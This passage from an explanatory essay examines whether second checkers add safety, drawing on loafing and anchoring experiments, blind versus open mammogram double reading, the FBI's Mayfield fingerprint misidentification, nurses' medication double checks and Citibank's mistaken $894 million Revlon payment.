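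Compensation is also of limited benefit to the organisation, because the extra effort goes towards work the weak partner fails to do. The pair may end up no better than two ordinary checkers.

People also work harder when the team cannot do without them. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed 302,576 swims in individual and relay races for *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*. The first swimmers in a relay put in less effort than in individual races, while later swimmers put in more, with effort rising steadily along the relay. This pattern appeared only under certain conditions. Effort may rise because fewer teammates remain to make up for a slow leg.

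Relay swimmers, however, each swim a separate leg, and every leg counts toward the team's time. A second checker who repeats the first one's work finds nothing new if the first caught every error. An accountant and a lawyer who check different parts of a contract resemble relay swimmers more than two accountants who check the same figures do.

Hertel, Nohe and colleagues (2018) found something similar when they asked employees to recall three occasions of working alone and three of working in a team. The employees rated their effort as higher in the team when their contribution had been indispensable. This evidence is closer to ordinary work, but self-ratings are a poor measure of loafing if people don't report their own.

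An audience can raise effort. Psychologists call this social facilitation, and it appears mostly in simple and well-practised tasks. In 1898 Norman Triplett reported that children turned a fishing reel faster when racing another child than when working alone. People may also try to outdo each other when someone can tell their results apart. Hertel and colleagues found that competition motivated people in one of their two studies, but only in teams that had not been together for long.

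The Berlin experiments gave these forces little chance to affect behaviour. A partition hid the partner's screen in the 2016 study, and a shared score meant that partners could not compete. Two pharmacists who work at one bench and can see what each other is doing might behave quite differently.

### How far the results apply at work

Nearly all the direct evidence on parallel checking comes from one research group and one kind of simulation. The participants in the 2016 study were in their twenties and had never done the task, and a missed fault harmed nobody. A nurse who checks an infusion pump is trained and professionally licensed, and a missed fault could harm a patient. Any of these differences might reduce loafing.

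The use of strangers as partners seems a weaker objection. Torka and colleagues expected teamwork to affect effort differently in new and established teams, but found no such difference. They also found no difference between more and less meaningful tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that important work protects against loafing, although a task rated as meaningful in an experiment is very different from one where a mistake could kill a patient.

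Laboratory experiments probably understate loafing, because participants know that researchers are watching them. The researchers who ran a later experiment with a robot partner make this point in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*. They expect much larger losses of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Cymek, who also worked on that experiment, calls the laboratory setting its main limitation and wants tests with skilled workers in real workplaces.

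The competing tasks could bias the results in either direction. People with a heavy workload may leave the checking to their partner, or they may decide the job is hard enough that their partner needs help. It is also unclear whether people put the effort they saved on checking into the other tasks. In 2016, Cymek and colleagues recorded how well participants ordered chemicals and changed coolant, but did not report the results. If people in pairs did better at those tasks, some of what looks like loafing was a sensible use of time, because the plant got better work on them in exchange for fewer checks.

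The shared score also matters because it made clear to participants that a partner's check was as good as their own. An employer who holds both signatories fully responsible would signal something different. Results from the individual-feedback groups suggest that such arrangements can greatly change behaviour.

On balance, the evidence shows that adding a second checker can change how much effort the first one makes, but it is too narrow to give a bank or hospital a percentage for its own calculations. The 25 per cent loss applies to people who check at the same time, share the credit and expect nobody to look at their individual work. Under many four-eyes rules, people check one after the other, and experiments on that arrangement have produced more mixed results.

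## Should the second reviewer see what the first one decided?

A second reviewer can treat the first reviewer's decision as useful information or as a reason not to look, and blind review prevents both. Cymek and Manzey published two experiments on the difference in 2022, and Cymek summarises them in the 2024 paper on simulated mammograms.

Participants in a simulated chemical plant did three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemicals. Some checked alone, and others were the first or second of two checkers. In the blind experiment, people in both positions checked about as much as people working alone. In the open experiment, first checkers did not check less than people working alone, but second checkers, who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, checked far less.

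The second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the task that they alone were responsible for, which makes it harder to defend their behaviour as a sensible use of time. Even so, pairs checked more chemicals and found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

### Searching for a letter in the noise

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants had to find the letter E, and ignore the letter F, in grainy images made to resemble mammograms. Each image was blurry until the participant moved a small sharpening window over it, so the software could record how much of the image they had searched and for how long. Participants saw four blocks of 80 images, with nine targets in each block. The frame around each set of four images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36, and participants had to keep pink frames to a minimum.

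In the blind experiment, with 60 people, those in pairs knew that their partner would not see their marks and that only the team's result would count. In the open experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed their partner had made. These marks were correct and complete for three blocks, but the last block had none, as if a reliable colleague had suddenly become tired. That was the only block in which Cymek could compare the targets everybody found.

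| Who was searching | Blind: targets found per block, out of 9 | Open: targets found in last block, out of 9 | Open: seconds per image | Open: false alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 3.58 | 3.21 | 7.62 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 | 8.89 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Pair | 6.38 | 6.06 | 16.04 | 4.28 |

The blind experiment showed no loafing. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, so two of them with independent misses would find about 64 per cent. The pairs found 71 per cent, because each member found somewhat more than a person working alone, though that difference could be chance. At the members' actual detection rates, independent misses would have given 6.5 targets found per block, slightly more than the pairs' 6.4. That gap implies a dependence of about 7 per cent, close to the "low" level on Swain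 and Guttmann's scale.

Over the whole blind experiment, a pair of inspectors found about 11 more targets than a single inspector and raised only 1.4 more false alarms.

The open experiment did not establish that second inspectors loafed. They spent 21 per cent less time on each image than first inspectors, but two thirds of that gap arose because first inspectors spent longer than people working alone. Second inspectors spent 8 per cent less time than people working alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did raise significantly fewer false alarms than either of the other groups.

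Second inspectors may still have known that they were making less effort. They agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.18 against 6.12 on a seven-point scale), though this difference just missed statistical significance.

After three blocks with a perfect partner, second inspectors still found 3.05 targets when the marks disappeared, almost as many as people working alone. The area they searched held steady or rose slightly. Cymek suggests that the large drop in 2022 may have come from the heavier workload. But with groups of about 20, the experiments could reliably detect only large differences between groups, so a moderate loss of effort could have gone unnoticed.

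### The partner who wasn't there

None of these people had a real partner. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining a first inspector's results with a second's. This matters a great deal in the open experiment but little in the blind one, where real partners would not have seen each other's work either.

The second inspectors' partner was a script that found every target for three blocks, while the real first inspectors found fewer than half. A second inspector in a real pair would have kept finding targets the first had missed, and might have worked harder. Cymek's open experiment may therefore exaggerate how much second inspectors relax behind an ordinary colleague.

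The script also never marked anything wrongly, so second inspectors, who could remove marks, had no wrong ones to remove or copy. The pair's 4.28 false alarms is in effect the sum of the two people's separate totals. It doesn't measure how many false alarms a second reviewer would correct, or how many they would accept because a colleague had made them. The experiment therefore tested effort much better than it tested anchoring.

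Two earlier studies that Cymek reviews support the idea that the partner's record matters. In Conte and Jacobs's document-checking task, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. Bertović's second inspectors did no worse when told that their predecessor was highly experienced, but they could see that this colleague had found only 66 per cent of the flaws in ultrasonic images of a copper component. Presumably the misses they could see influenced them more than the colleague's reputation. In another of Bertović's experiments, people who knew that a second inspection would follow found as many flaws as people working alone.

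So people seem to check least carefully when they follow a good reviewer who has left them few errors to find. This usually does little harm, but it becomes harmful when the good reviewer has a bad day or makes a mistake with confidence.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening provides evidence from real practice. In many European programmes, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, and later diagnoses show which cancers they missed.

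A second reader who doesn't know the first reader's decision finds more cancers. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings. The first readers' decisions led to 2,928 recalls for further tests, which found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. That is 13 per cent more cancers, with about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer found. Cymek's pairs had found about eight extra targets for each extra false alarm, so the laboratory task greatly understates how many false alarms accompany each extra detection in a clinic.

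The best comparison of blind with open reading comes from the south of the Netherlands. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) covered 87,487 screenings in a programme that alternated between the two methods every month. If either reader wanted further tests, the woman had them. The researchers then followed the women for two years to find cancers the screening had missed. Blind reading caught 83 per cent of cancers and open reading 76 per cent.

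Under that rule, a first reader's referral stood even if the second reader disagreed, so copying it had no effect. The loss probably came from second readers who saw that a colleague had passed a mammogram and passed it too.

Blind reading also sent more healthy women for tests, with false alarms rising from 2.2 to 2.6 per cent of screenings. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred at non-blinded or blinded*, by Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, reports that more women had biopsies too. Among women without cancer, one type of needle biopsy rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screenings and another from 4.7 to 5.9.

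In England, by contrast, a third reader or a group decides when the two readers disagree. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined 1.12 million English screenings, about a third of them with a blind second reader, and looked first for anchoring. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, a blind second reader agreed 69.8 per cent of the time and one who could see the decision agreed 74.7 per cent. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader did so in 2.3 per cent of cases, whether blind or not. English readers seem to have been influenced by a colleague's decision to recall a woman but not by a decision not to, the reverse of what the Dutch results suggest.

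The effect on recalls is reversed as well. In England, blind reading went with slightly fewer recalls:

| Programme | Women recalled: blind | Women recalled: open | Cancers caught: blind | Cancers caught: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, either reader can refer | 3.3% | 2.8% | 83% | 76% |
| Netherlands, with a third reader added afterwards as a test | 2.2% | 2.3% | 76% | 73% |
| England, with a third reader or group | 4.0% | 4.2% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

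How disagreements are handled explains most of this. Blind readers disagree more often, so blind reading leads to more recalls if every disagreement means a recall. If a third reader decides instead, more doubtful cases get another look, and many of those women avoid a recall. A second reader who copies a doubtful recall takes that chance away, because the third reader sees only the cases on which the first two disagree.

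The middle row of the table supports this account. Klompenhouwer's team later asked a third reader to judge the cases on which the original Dutch readers had disagreed. This removed the extra referrals from blind reading, but the third reader also wrongly cleared some women who had cancer. Even so, blind reading with a third reader caught the same share of cancers as open reading without one, and recalled about a fifth fewer women. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the third reader's decisions came after the fact and did not affect anyone's care, and nobody tested the difference between the blind and open versions statistically.

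The English comparison is weaker than the Dutch one because most centres used only one of the two methods. First readers see no earlier decision under either method, yet they also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind (5.09 against 5.35 per cent). So part of the difference must come from the centres, or from first readers behaving differently when a colleague will see their decision. Six centres that used both methods showed a similar fall in recalls. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ, but 22.1 per cent of the women recalled under blind reading had cancer, compared with 20.6 per cent under open reading.

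The first decision may influence the second reviewer more when the first reviewer is more senior. In breast cancer screening in north-east Scotland, the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 screenings by 11 readers. Second readers agreed more with a first reader who had more years of experience than they did, and less with one who had fewer. For four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test in both positions, the level of agreement differed significantly between reading first and reading second.

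Pairs who agreed more did not find fewer cancers. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had just 81 pairs, some with few cases, and did not count cancers that appeared between screenings. It also could not establish who had looked at the first opinion. A junior reader who copies a senior one will often copy a correct answer, so the copying is hard to notice in the results.

### The fingerprint from Madrid

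Anchoring can do more damage when several experts review a single difficult judgement in turn. In 2004 the FBI required a second examiner to verify every fingerprint identification, and the verifier knew what the first had concluded. The Office of the Inspector General, the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, investigated one failure of that procedure in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

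On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent the FBI an image of it. The FBI's computer searched databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people and listed the closest candidates. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, decided that the print matched the fourth of 20 candidates on one list, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield.

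The DOJ Office of the Inspector General traced how several colleagues then reviewed the match. Green first showed the two images to a unit chief, Michael Wieners, who said the comparison looked good. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, as the official verifier, and Massey confirmed the match on 19 March. Wieners then discussed the match with Green and Massey. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger and had given Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch.

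Two more examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences as well as similarities, and stopped for lack of time. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Finally, another unit chief did a "peer review" of the report's format and contents, but not of the fingerprint. Five people besides Green had handled the identification, but only Massey had the job of examining the prints afresh.

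On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, without finding out why, its laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" in the match. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, agreed with the FBI. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in custody.

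The two men's prints were unusually similar, with as many as ten features of the print from Madrid broadly consistent with both fingers. A computer that searches millions of prints for the closest match is also good at finding the wrong person whose print is most likely to fool an examiner. All the FBI reviewers started from that same candidate, so this was partly a common-cause error.

Anchoring had also begun before anyone reviewed Green's work. Green charted 15 points of agreement, but five of them matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print, finding features in the blurred print because they knew where to look.

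The first verdict's influence on the reviewers is less certain. An international panel of fingerprint experts called the later examinations "tainted" by knowledge of Green's conclusion. Wieners admitted that respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review, but he was not the formal verifier. The Inspector General's office did not find enough evidence that the procedure had biased Massey, who declined an interview and had left no notes. Massey had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion.

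The office also gave weight to the fact that Moses, who had no reason to fear contradicting the FBI, made the same mistake. This is good evidence that the error did not require pressure from colleagues, but much weaker evidence against anchoring, because Moses knew the FBI had made the identification he was reviewing. He later recalled the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Knowing an earlier answer makes agreement easier, but not inevitable. The Spanish police still disagreed with the FBI, even though Green had prepared charts of the supposed match for them.

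The laboratory's record was ambiguous too. Wieners had run the unit since 2001 and had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. First examiners may have been careful, or verifiers may have been reluctant to object because a supervisor would then have to decide which colleague was wrong. After the scandal, the FBI had different examiners, who did not know the original conclusions, recheck 16 earlier identifications from digital images. They confirmed all 16, which suggests that most open verifications had endorsed correct answers.

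The FBI's review teams proposed one blind verification per case, in which the verifier would also receive decoy prints, and up to a tenth of these packages would contain no match. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General supported the idea but warned that verifiers would know which check was blind and could relax for the rest. It preferred to scatter false matches among all verifications, so that a verifier could never be sure that a colleague had already found a match. It also suggested that when a verifier refused to confirm a match, new examiners should start again, because a discussion might talk the verifier into agreeing.

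### What open review has to offer

Open review can save work, though Cymek's laboratory results don't clearly show it. Second inspectors were faster when they saw the first inspectors' marks, but first inspectors were slower, and the pair spent 16.0 seconds per image in the open experiment against 15.3 in the blind one. In screening, the saving comes from having fewer disagreements to settle. Based on figures from de Vries and colleagues, a pair with an agreement score of 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the third reader than a pair at 0.4. But if the second reader agrees only because the first has already decided, the programme saves time by losing an independent check.

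Showing the second reviewer the first decision can also reduce false alarms, at least where nobody settles disagreements. In the Dutch programme, this open reading spared about four women per 1,000 an unnecessary referral, but about 0.6 more cancers per 1,000 appeared between screenings. That is roughly one for every seven false alarms avoided. A cancer screening programme probably should not accept that rate, though an organisation that checks expense claims might.

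The most attractive benefit of showing the second reviewer the first decision is that the first reviewer may take more care. When Cymek's first inspectors knew a partner would see their marks, they spent 17 per cent longer on each image than people working alone. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it fits the finding in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* that people who expect individual feedback keep checking. An organisation can get this benefit and keep blind review if the first reviewer knows that a colleague will see the work, and the colleague sees it only after recording their own decision. If a third person also settles disagreements, blind review is the better choice for experienced reviewers whenever a missed error would have serious consequences.

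New reviewers, however, could start as second readers who can see the first reader's marks, as de Vries and colleagues and Cymek both suggest. Cymek would pair them with a first reader who is fairly good but not perfect, so that they learn what to look for from the correct marks and learn from the missing ones that a second search is worthwhile.

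## What do double checks of medicines achieve in hospitals?

The double check that nurses make before giving a medicine is one of the most studied four-eyes rules. Two nurses each confirm the patient, drug and dose, and usually the route and time. Some hospitals require this for every medicine, and others only for dangerous ones such as opioids, insulin and chemotherapy.

### Independent and primed checks

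Under the written policy of one children's hospital in Sydney, the second nurse must read the order, confirm that the dose suits the child's weight, look up when the child last had the drug, repeat the calculation and inspect what is in the syringe. Neither nurse may tell the other any details beforehand, so this is the independent check that ISMP recommends. If the first nurse names the drug or the dose while asking for help, the check is called primed.

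*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses at this hospital give more than 5,100 doses to some 1,500 children. The policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses made one for only 36 (1 per cent). They made a primed check for 92.5 per cent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest. An auditor who counted signatures would have found that nurses followed the rule for more than 90 per cent of the doses it covered.

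Most research on double-checking therefore probably measures primed checks, whatever the hospital's policy required. Researchers have seldom recorded which kind they were watching.

### Errors on real wards

The classic comparison is a trial in an Australian geriatric unit, published by Kruse and colleagues in 1992. One ward switched from double to single checking, another switched the other way, and a third double-checked throughout. Nurses gave 129,234 doses over 46 weeks, and the researchers recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checking and 2.12 with double checking.

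Kruse and colleagues found 29 per cent fewer errors with double checking than with single checking, but this was only about one fewer for every 1,160 doses. A small time-and-motion study on a geriatric ward estimated that single checking would save 17 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, double checking would take about 20 hours of nurses' time for each recorded error it prevented. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) reports that Kruse and colleagues doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

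Even the 29 per cent is uncertain. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, point out that errors fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because nurses knew that researchers were counting. The trial also relied on voluntary reports from staff for some kinds of error. Observers who watch nurses directly typically find errors in 20 to 25 per cent of doses, around 70 or more times the rate in Kruse's trial. Definitions of error differ, but the trial probably recorded only a small fraction of the errors, and double checking may have affected the rest differently.

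Koyama and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2018 and found 13 studies that measured either the effect of double checking or how often nurses did it. They rated three as good, and only two of those compared error rates. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

A trial of 5,238 insulin injections shows how easily the way errors are counted can bias a comparison of single and double checking. Researchers searched medical records for errors in the single-check group but relied on anonymous self-reports in the double-check group. People report only some of their errors, so this favoured double checking. Even so, the difference between the groups was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurse giving many doses.

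The most favourable result from a real ward comes from Finland, where observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were 56 per cent lower when nurses double-checked. But nobody assigned the checks at random, and the nurses who skipped them may have been busier or less careful in other ways.

The Sydney study has the same weakness, though it was larger and the reviewer who identified the errors did not know which doses nurses had double-checked. Where the policy required a double check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 without. The count is high partly because it includes departures from hospital policy and from the manufacturer's instructions. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, with a plausible range from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. That range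 is too wide to confirm, as Westbrook claims it does, that double checking as nurses practise it has no safety benefit. Only 231 doses lacked a full double check, so the comparison could have missed a useful effect.

Nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which the policy made a second check optional. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses, against 37 for similar medicines that one nurse had checked alone, a statistically significant difference. Only seven of these voluntary checks were independent, so priming cannot be the whole reason that the mandatory checks achieved so little. A nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd may get a more attentive check than one who asks because the rule requires it. Nurses may also have asked for a second check when they had more time, and made fewer errors for that reason.

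Incident reports offer a little more support. Manias, Street and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, analysed 11,540 reported errors from 16 Australian hospitals. The odds that an error had possibly or probably harmed the patient were about 10 per cent lower where staff had double-checked. But the data include only reported errors, so they cannot show how many errors the checks prevented.

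### Trials with planted errors

In a simulation, researchers know how many errors there are to find. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, which required a double check, or the sedative midazolam, which did not. Each pair faced a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Pairs who double-checked caught each error more often, but two thirds of them still missed the wrong dose. The comparison is also less clear because the two groups gave different drugs, and nurses may be warier of insulin whatever the rule.

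Westbrook's group published a larger trial in 2026, the first to test independent checks properly. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals each gave some sets of medicines under single checking and others under independent double checking, in random order. The researchers planted 640 chances to catch an error. The table shows the results beside those of Douglass and colleagues and of a smaller simulation with 21 nurses at a British children's hospital.

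| Simulation | Errors found, single check | Errors found, double check |
|---|---|---|
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong drug | 54% | 100% |
| British children's hospital | 64% | 88% |
| 2026 trial, all nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| 2026 trial, under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| 2026 trial, more experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% |

If the two nurses in the 2026 trial had worked at full effort and missed errors independently, they would have found about 89 per cent of the errors. The second nurse therefore added about half of the gain expected under those conditions. On Swain and Guttmann's scale this corresponds to a dependence of 49 per cent, almost exactly their "high" level, although the nurses had not told each other anything. The figure combines the effects of lower effort and of errors that both nurses found hard to see.

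Experienced nurses' checks were much closer to independent, with a dependence of about 17 per cent. Nurses with less than five years' experience gained nothing from double checking. They found 73 per cent of errors alone and 67 per cent in pairs, though the difference could be chance, so the trial doesn't show that two junior nurses are worse than one. They found 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers, which suggests that first checkers found only about 58 per cent and the second check caught some of the errors they missed. These nurses loafed even though the two checks were done independently, whereas Cymek's blind inspectors had not.

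Westbrook writes that nurses in this trial were 10 per cent less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. This figure seems to describe how well an individual nurse did when a colleague would also check, rather than the pair's combined performance, since pairs as a whole found more errors than nurses working alone.

### What nurses leave out

When researchers let staff double-check in their usual way, the checks are much less thorough than the policy requires. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025), 86 pairs of staff from a Swiss geriatric department prepared morphine for a mannequin. The department required an independent double check for opioids. The typical pair completed one of the seven elements of a proper check. Just under half checked the dose, a quarter checked the patient's identity and 9 per cent checked the route. About 40 per cent of pairs failed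 to notice that the name on the wristband did not match the record.

Double checks fail partly because nurses skip steps, but nurses also miss errors in the steps they do check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were already present when nurses began their double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step containing the error but missed it. Emergencies are a hard test, but better compliance could have helped in at most the other 15 cases.

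*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip double checks and how hospitals have tried to get them done. The most common reasons for skipping them are that no second nurse is free, somebody interrupts, the medicine room is crowded, or the ward is too busy. In a survey of 48 British children's nurses, 85 per cent named interruptions as a barrier and 65 per cent named the lack of a second nurse. Newly qualified nurses in Australia double-checked 97 per cent of the time in the medicine room, where colleagues were already present, but 80 per cent of the time at the bedside.

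Nurses also decide which checks matter. They are more likely to ask for one when a drug seems dangerous, a calculation is hard or they don't know the medicine well. This is sensible up to a point, but it relies on the nurse noticing the risk, and a nurse who has misread an order sees no reason to ask for a check.

The step nurses omit most is independently checking the dose calculation, which takes longer than glancing at a label. A second person should be especially useful here, because two people seldom make the same arithmetic mistake. At a British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of 15 steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but independently checked the calculation only 30 per cent of the time.

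Training alone may not help. A neonatal unit in Malaysia gave its nurses lectures, feedback, posters and a new written procedure. A year after the first observations, the share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation had fallen from 79 to 5 per cent, mainly because nurses could not find a free colleague or did not want to interrupt one. At an American rehabilitation hospital, recorded double checks of insulin rose from 35 to 72 per cent after it introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign. But a signature does not prove that the nurse checked the dose, so the stickers may have changed the paperwork more than the checking.

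The most convincing improvement came from an American children's hospital, which added the infusion pump check to the pause staff already took before procedures. Compliance with the check rose from zero to 90 per cent, and staff caught four programming errors before they reached a child.

### Shared responsibility and senior colleagues

Interviews suggest that a second nurse can weaken the check as well as strengthen it. Schwappach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which nurses said that double checking made individuals feel less responsible, because someone else would catch their mistakes. In their own survey of 274 Swiss cancer nurses, 49 per cent agreed that the double check shares responsibility. Thirty per cent thought some colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15 per cent said they did so themselves.

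Ninety-four per cent of the same nurses were convinced that the check was beneficial as their unit performed it, although 28 per cent also called it a superficial routine in everyday practice. Ninety-five per cent found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. That reassurance has some value to people who handle such drugs every day, but it also gives them a reason to look less closely.

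Differences in rank also weaken double checks. Zhao and colleagues describe interviews with 19 nurses at a New Zealand children's hospital, where junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. Some even hesitated to ask a senior nurse for a check because they feared annoying her or seeming to doubt her expertise. In an Australian study, new nurses were less likely to double-check when they saw senior colleagues skip the check.

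These accounts rely on what nurses remember and feel, and the groups were small. But observers also saw deference in the trial by Douglass and colleagues, where some nurses who doubted a dose dropped their doubts after the second nurse reassured or hurried them. In those pairs, one nurse had noticed something wrong, and the double check helped the error go uncorrected.

Nurses may also come to prefer checking medicines alone. Schwappach and colleagues describe a hospital whose nurses strongly opposed a move to single checking. Eighteen months after the change, they welcomed it and said it made them feel more accountable.

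### Should hospitals keep the rule?

Westbrook wants hospitals to drop mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. Each check takes 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which adds up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital, according to the Sydney study. Nurses could spend that time watching patients or giving urgent drugs sooner. An American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs, followed 4,417 children over 40 months, and saw no rise in errors, deaths or length of stay.

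That result is more reassuring about the average than about disasters. Koyama and colleagues note that only 1 to 4 per cent of administration errors cause harm, and that the main value of a double check might be in preventing a rare catastrophe. A single unit could easily go 40 months without such a catastrophe under either rule.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, ISMP agreed that good studies were scarce but still defended independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The 2026 trial gives this position some support, at least for experienced nurses.

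The evidence is consistent with either a small average benefit or no benefit from double checks as nurses usually make them. Independent checks by experienced nurses seem to work better, but they took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, and most nurses in the trial said they could not do them on a busy ward. A hospital could probably find time for independent checks of a short list of its most dangerous drugs. No study has yet shown whether this would reduce errors, because nurses on real wards so rarely check independently.

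## Why did three approvals at Citibank miss an $894 million mistake?

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders refused to return their share, and the bank sued them. Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, describes what each of the three approvers did.

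### How the money left the bank

Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. Revlon did not have to repay the principal, the sum it had borrowed, until 2023. But one group of lenders was leaving the loan that day, and Revlon wanted to pay the interest it owed so far.

Flexcube, the bank's loan software, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, then rebuild the loan with the lenders who remained. Every lender would then receive interest. To stop the principal from going out too, staff had to direct it to a "wash account" inside the bank.

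According to the bank's manual, this required setting three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to the wash account. If staff did not override the default, Flexcube would send the money out by wire.

Citibank required three people to handle each wire, one more than ordinary maker-checker control requires, and staff called the rule "six eyes". Banking Dive reported from the trial that the maker and the checker usually worked for Wipro, an outside technology company, and the final approver for Citi. The approver that day was Vinny Fratta, a senior manager who had run the group since 2012.

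The maker set the PRINCIPAL field to the wash account and left the FRONT and FUND fields unchanged. The checker reviewed the entry, found nothing wrong and emailed Fratta for final approval, noting that the principal was set to go to the wash account. Fratta replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

When the checker carried out the last steps, Flexcube displayed a warning that ended: "Funds will be sent out of the bank. Do you want to continue?" The warning did not give the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the checker expected a message like this and clicked "yes".

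The checker found the discrepancy the next morning during a routine review of the previous day's transactions. Fratta wrote "Oh my" to him at 9:51 and asked how large the overpayment was.

The 315 recipients had little reason to raise the alarm sooner. According to the trial report in Asia Insurance Post, the lenders who kept the money said the transfers were exactly what Revlon owed them. The wires therefore looked like an early repayment, whereas a random sum might have prompted a phone call.

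Lenders had returned about $390 million by the time of the trial, and Furman ruled that the others could keep the rest. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed this ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) because the loan was not yet due and the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment.

### One false belief, held by three people

The maker, the checker and Fratta all believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough. This was a common-cause error. It made their three reviews completely dependent in this case, so three approvals gave no more protection against the mistake than one would have.

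It is easy to see why the approvers believed the principal would stay in the bank. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a screen on which the user had clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account. Someone who wanted to keep the principal in the bank would have taken that line as confirmation. Nothing in the labels FRONT and FUND indicated that those fields also affected where the principal went.

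The three also presumably learned the software from the same people and the same past transactions, since Fratta managed both the Citi staff and the Wipro staff in the group. Fratta had the authority to stop the payment, but his seniority didn't give him a different understanding of Flexcube.

Blind review would probably not have helped. The checker's note told Fratta what to expect, much like the nurse who names the dose while asking for a check, so anchoring may have contributed. But if Fratta had entered the transaction himself without seeing anyone else's work, he would have set the same single field. Making the checker retype the entries would have failed for the same reason.

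### Did anyone slack off?

There is little evidence that lack of effort was to blame. In his reply, Fratta named the principal, the one thing that could go badly wrong, and gave a reason for believing it was safe. Someone signing without looking could have just written "approved". He first blamed the mistaken payment on a technical failure, as someone might who had considered the entry and thought it correct, although someone who had barely looked might have done the same. Vincent Farrell, Citi's head of North American loan operations, rejected the term "fat-finger mistake" and testified that staff had not carried out the steps needed to pay interest alone.

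The correct instruction was in the manual, and any of the three people who handled the payment could have looked it up for an unusual transaction worth nearly $900 million. But the bank could process hundreds of wires a day through Flexcube, which leaves little time to consult manuals. Each person may also have felt less need to look because two others were involved. Fratta later told the court that he was "one of the humans responsible for the error", but that is weak evidence of how responsible he felt when he approved the payment.

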